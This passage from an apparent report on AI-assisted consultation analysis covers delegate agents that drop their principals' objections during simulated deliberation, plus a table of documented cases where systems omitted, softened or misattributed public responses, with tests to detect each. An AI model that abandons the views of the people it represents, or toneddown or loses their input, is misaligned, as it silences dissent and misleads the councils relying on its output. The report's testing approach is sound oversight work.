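A council therefore can't correct a simulated consensus by subtracting a fixed amount. If Ben's agent gives up his objection during a discussion, the council could show Ben the arguments that came before the concession and ask whether they change his mind. If they do, the agent may have represented him well. If agents keep conceding when the people they represent wouldn't, the discussion is removing dissent, even if every agent described its person's opinion accurately at the start.

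### Failures in use

In the failures documented so far in practical use, the system ignored a contribution, softened it, or credited it to the wrong person or subject.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | A test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot in Lambeth omitted some of the responses that staff pasted in | Ignored | Match every response to the output |
| The approved theme list in a Scottish consultation lacked themes from Consult's longer list | Ignored, after human editing | Have analysts read a sample without seeing the list |
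| Some Greenwich reports did not show how many people had raised an issue | Softened, because a common objection could look like an isolated one | Compare the report with analysts' counts |
| Canada's official summaries toned down some urgent or hostile views | Softened | Ask respondents whether the wording is strong enough |
| PlanAI attached some Greenwich comments to the wrong policies | Credited to the wrong subject | Have officers assign a sample to policies themselves |
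| An AI-assisted interview study put quotations under the wrong participants' names | Credited to the wrong person | Search each participant's transcript for the quotation |

An exclusion test could detect the responses that Lambeth's chatbot ignored, but it would probably miss the misplaced Greenwich comments, because removing one of them would still change the output. A comparison that disregards where text appears would also miss them, because their words are in the output, though under the wrong policy. Member checking did not catch the misattributed quotations either.

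Once a council knows which responses are missing, it can check whether they have something in common. Suppose a system ignores 30 of 600 responses, and 60 of the 600 respondents oppose the closure. Random loss would remove three opponents on average. If nine of the missing responses came from opponents, the probability of losing at least that many by chance would be about 0.0015, and the council should look for a cause. If four came from opponents, random loss would remove at least that many about a third of the time, so the council would have no evidence of bias against opponents. It would still need to read the 30 missing responses.
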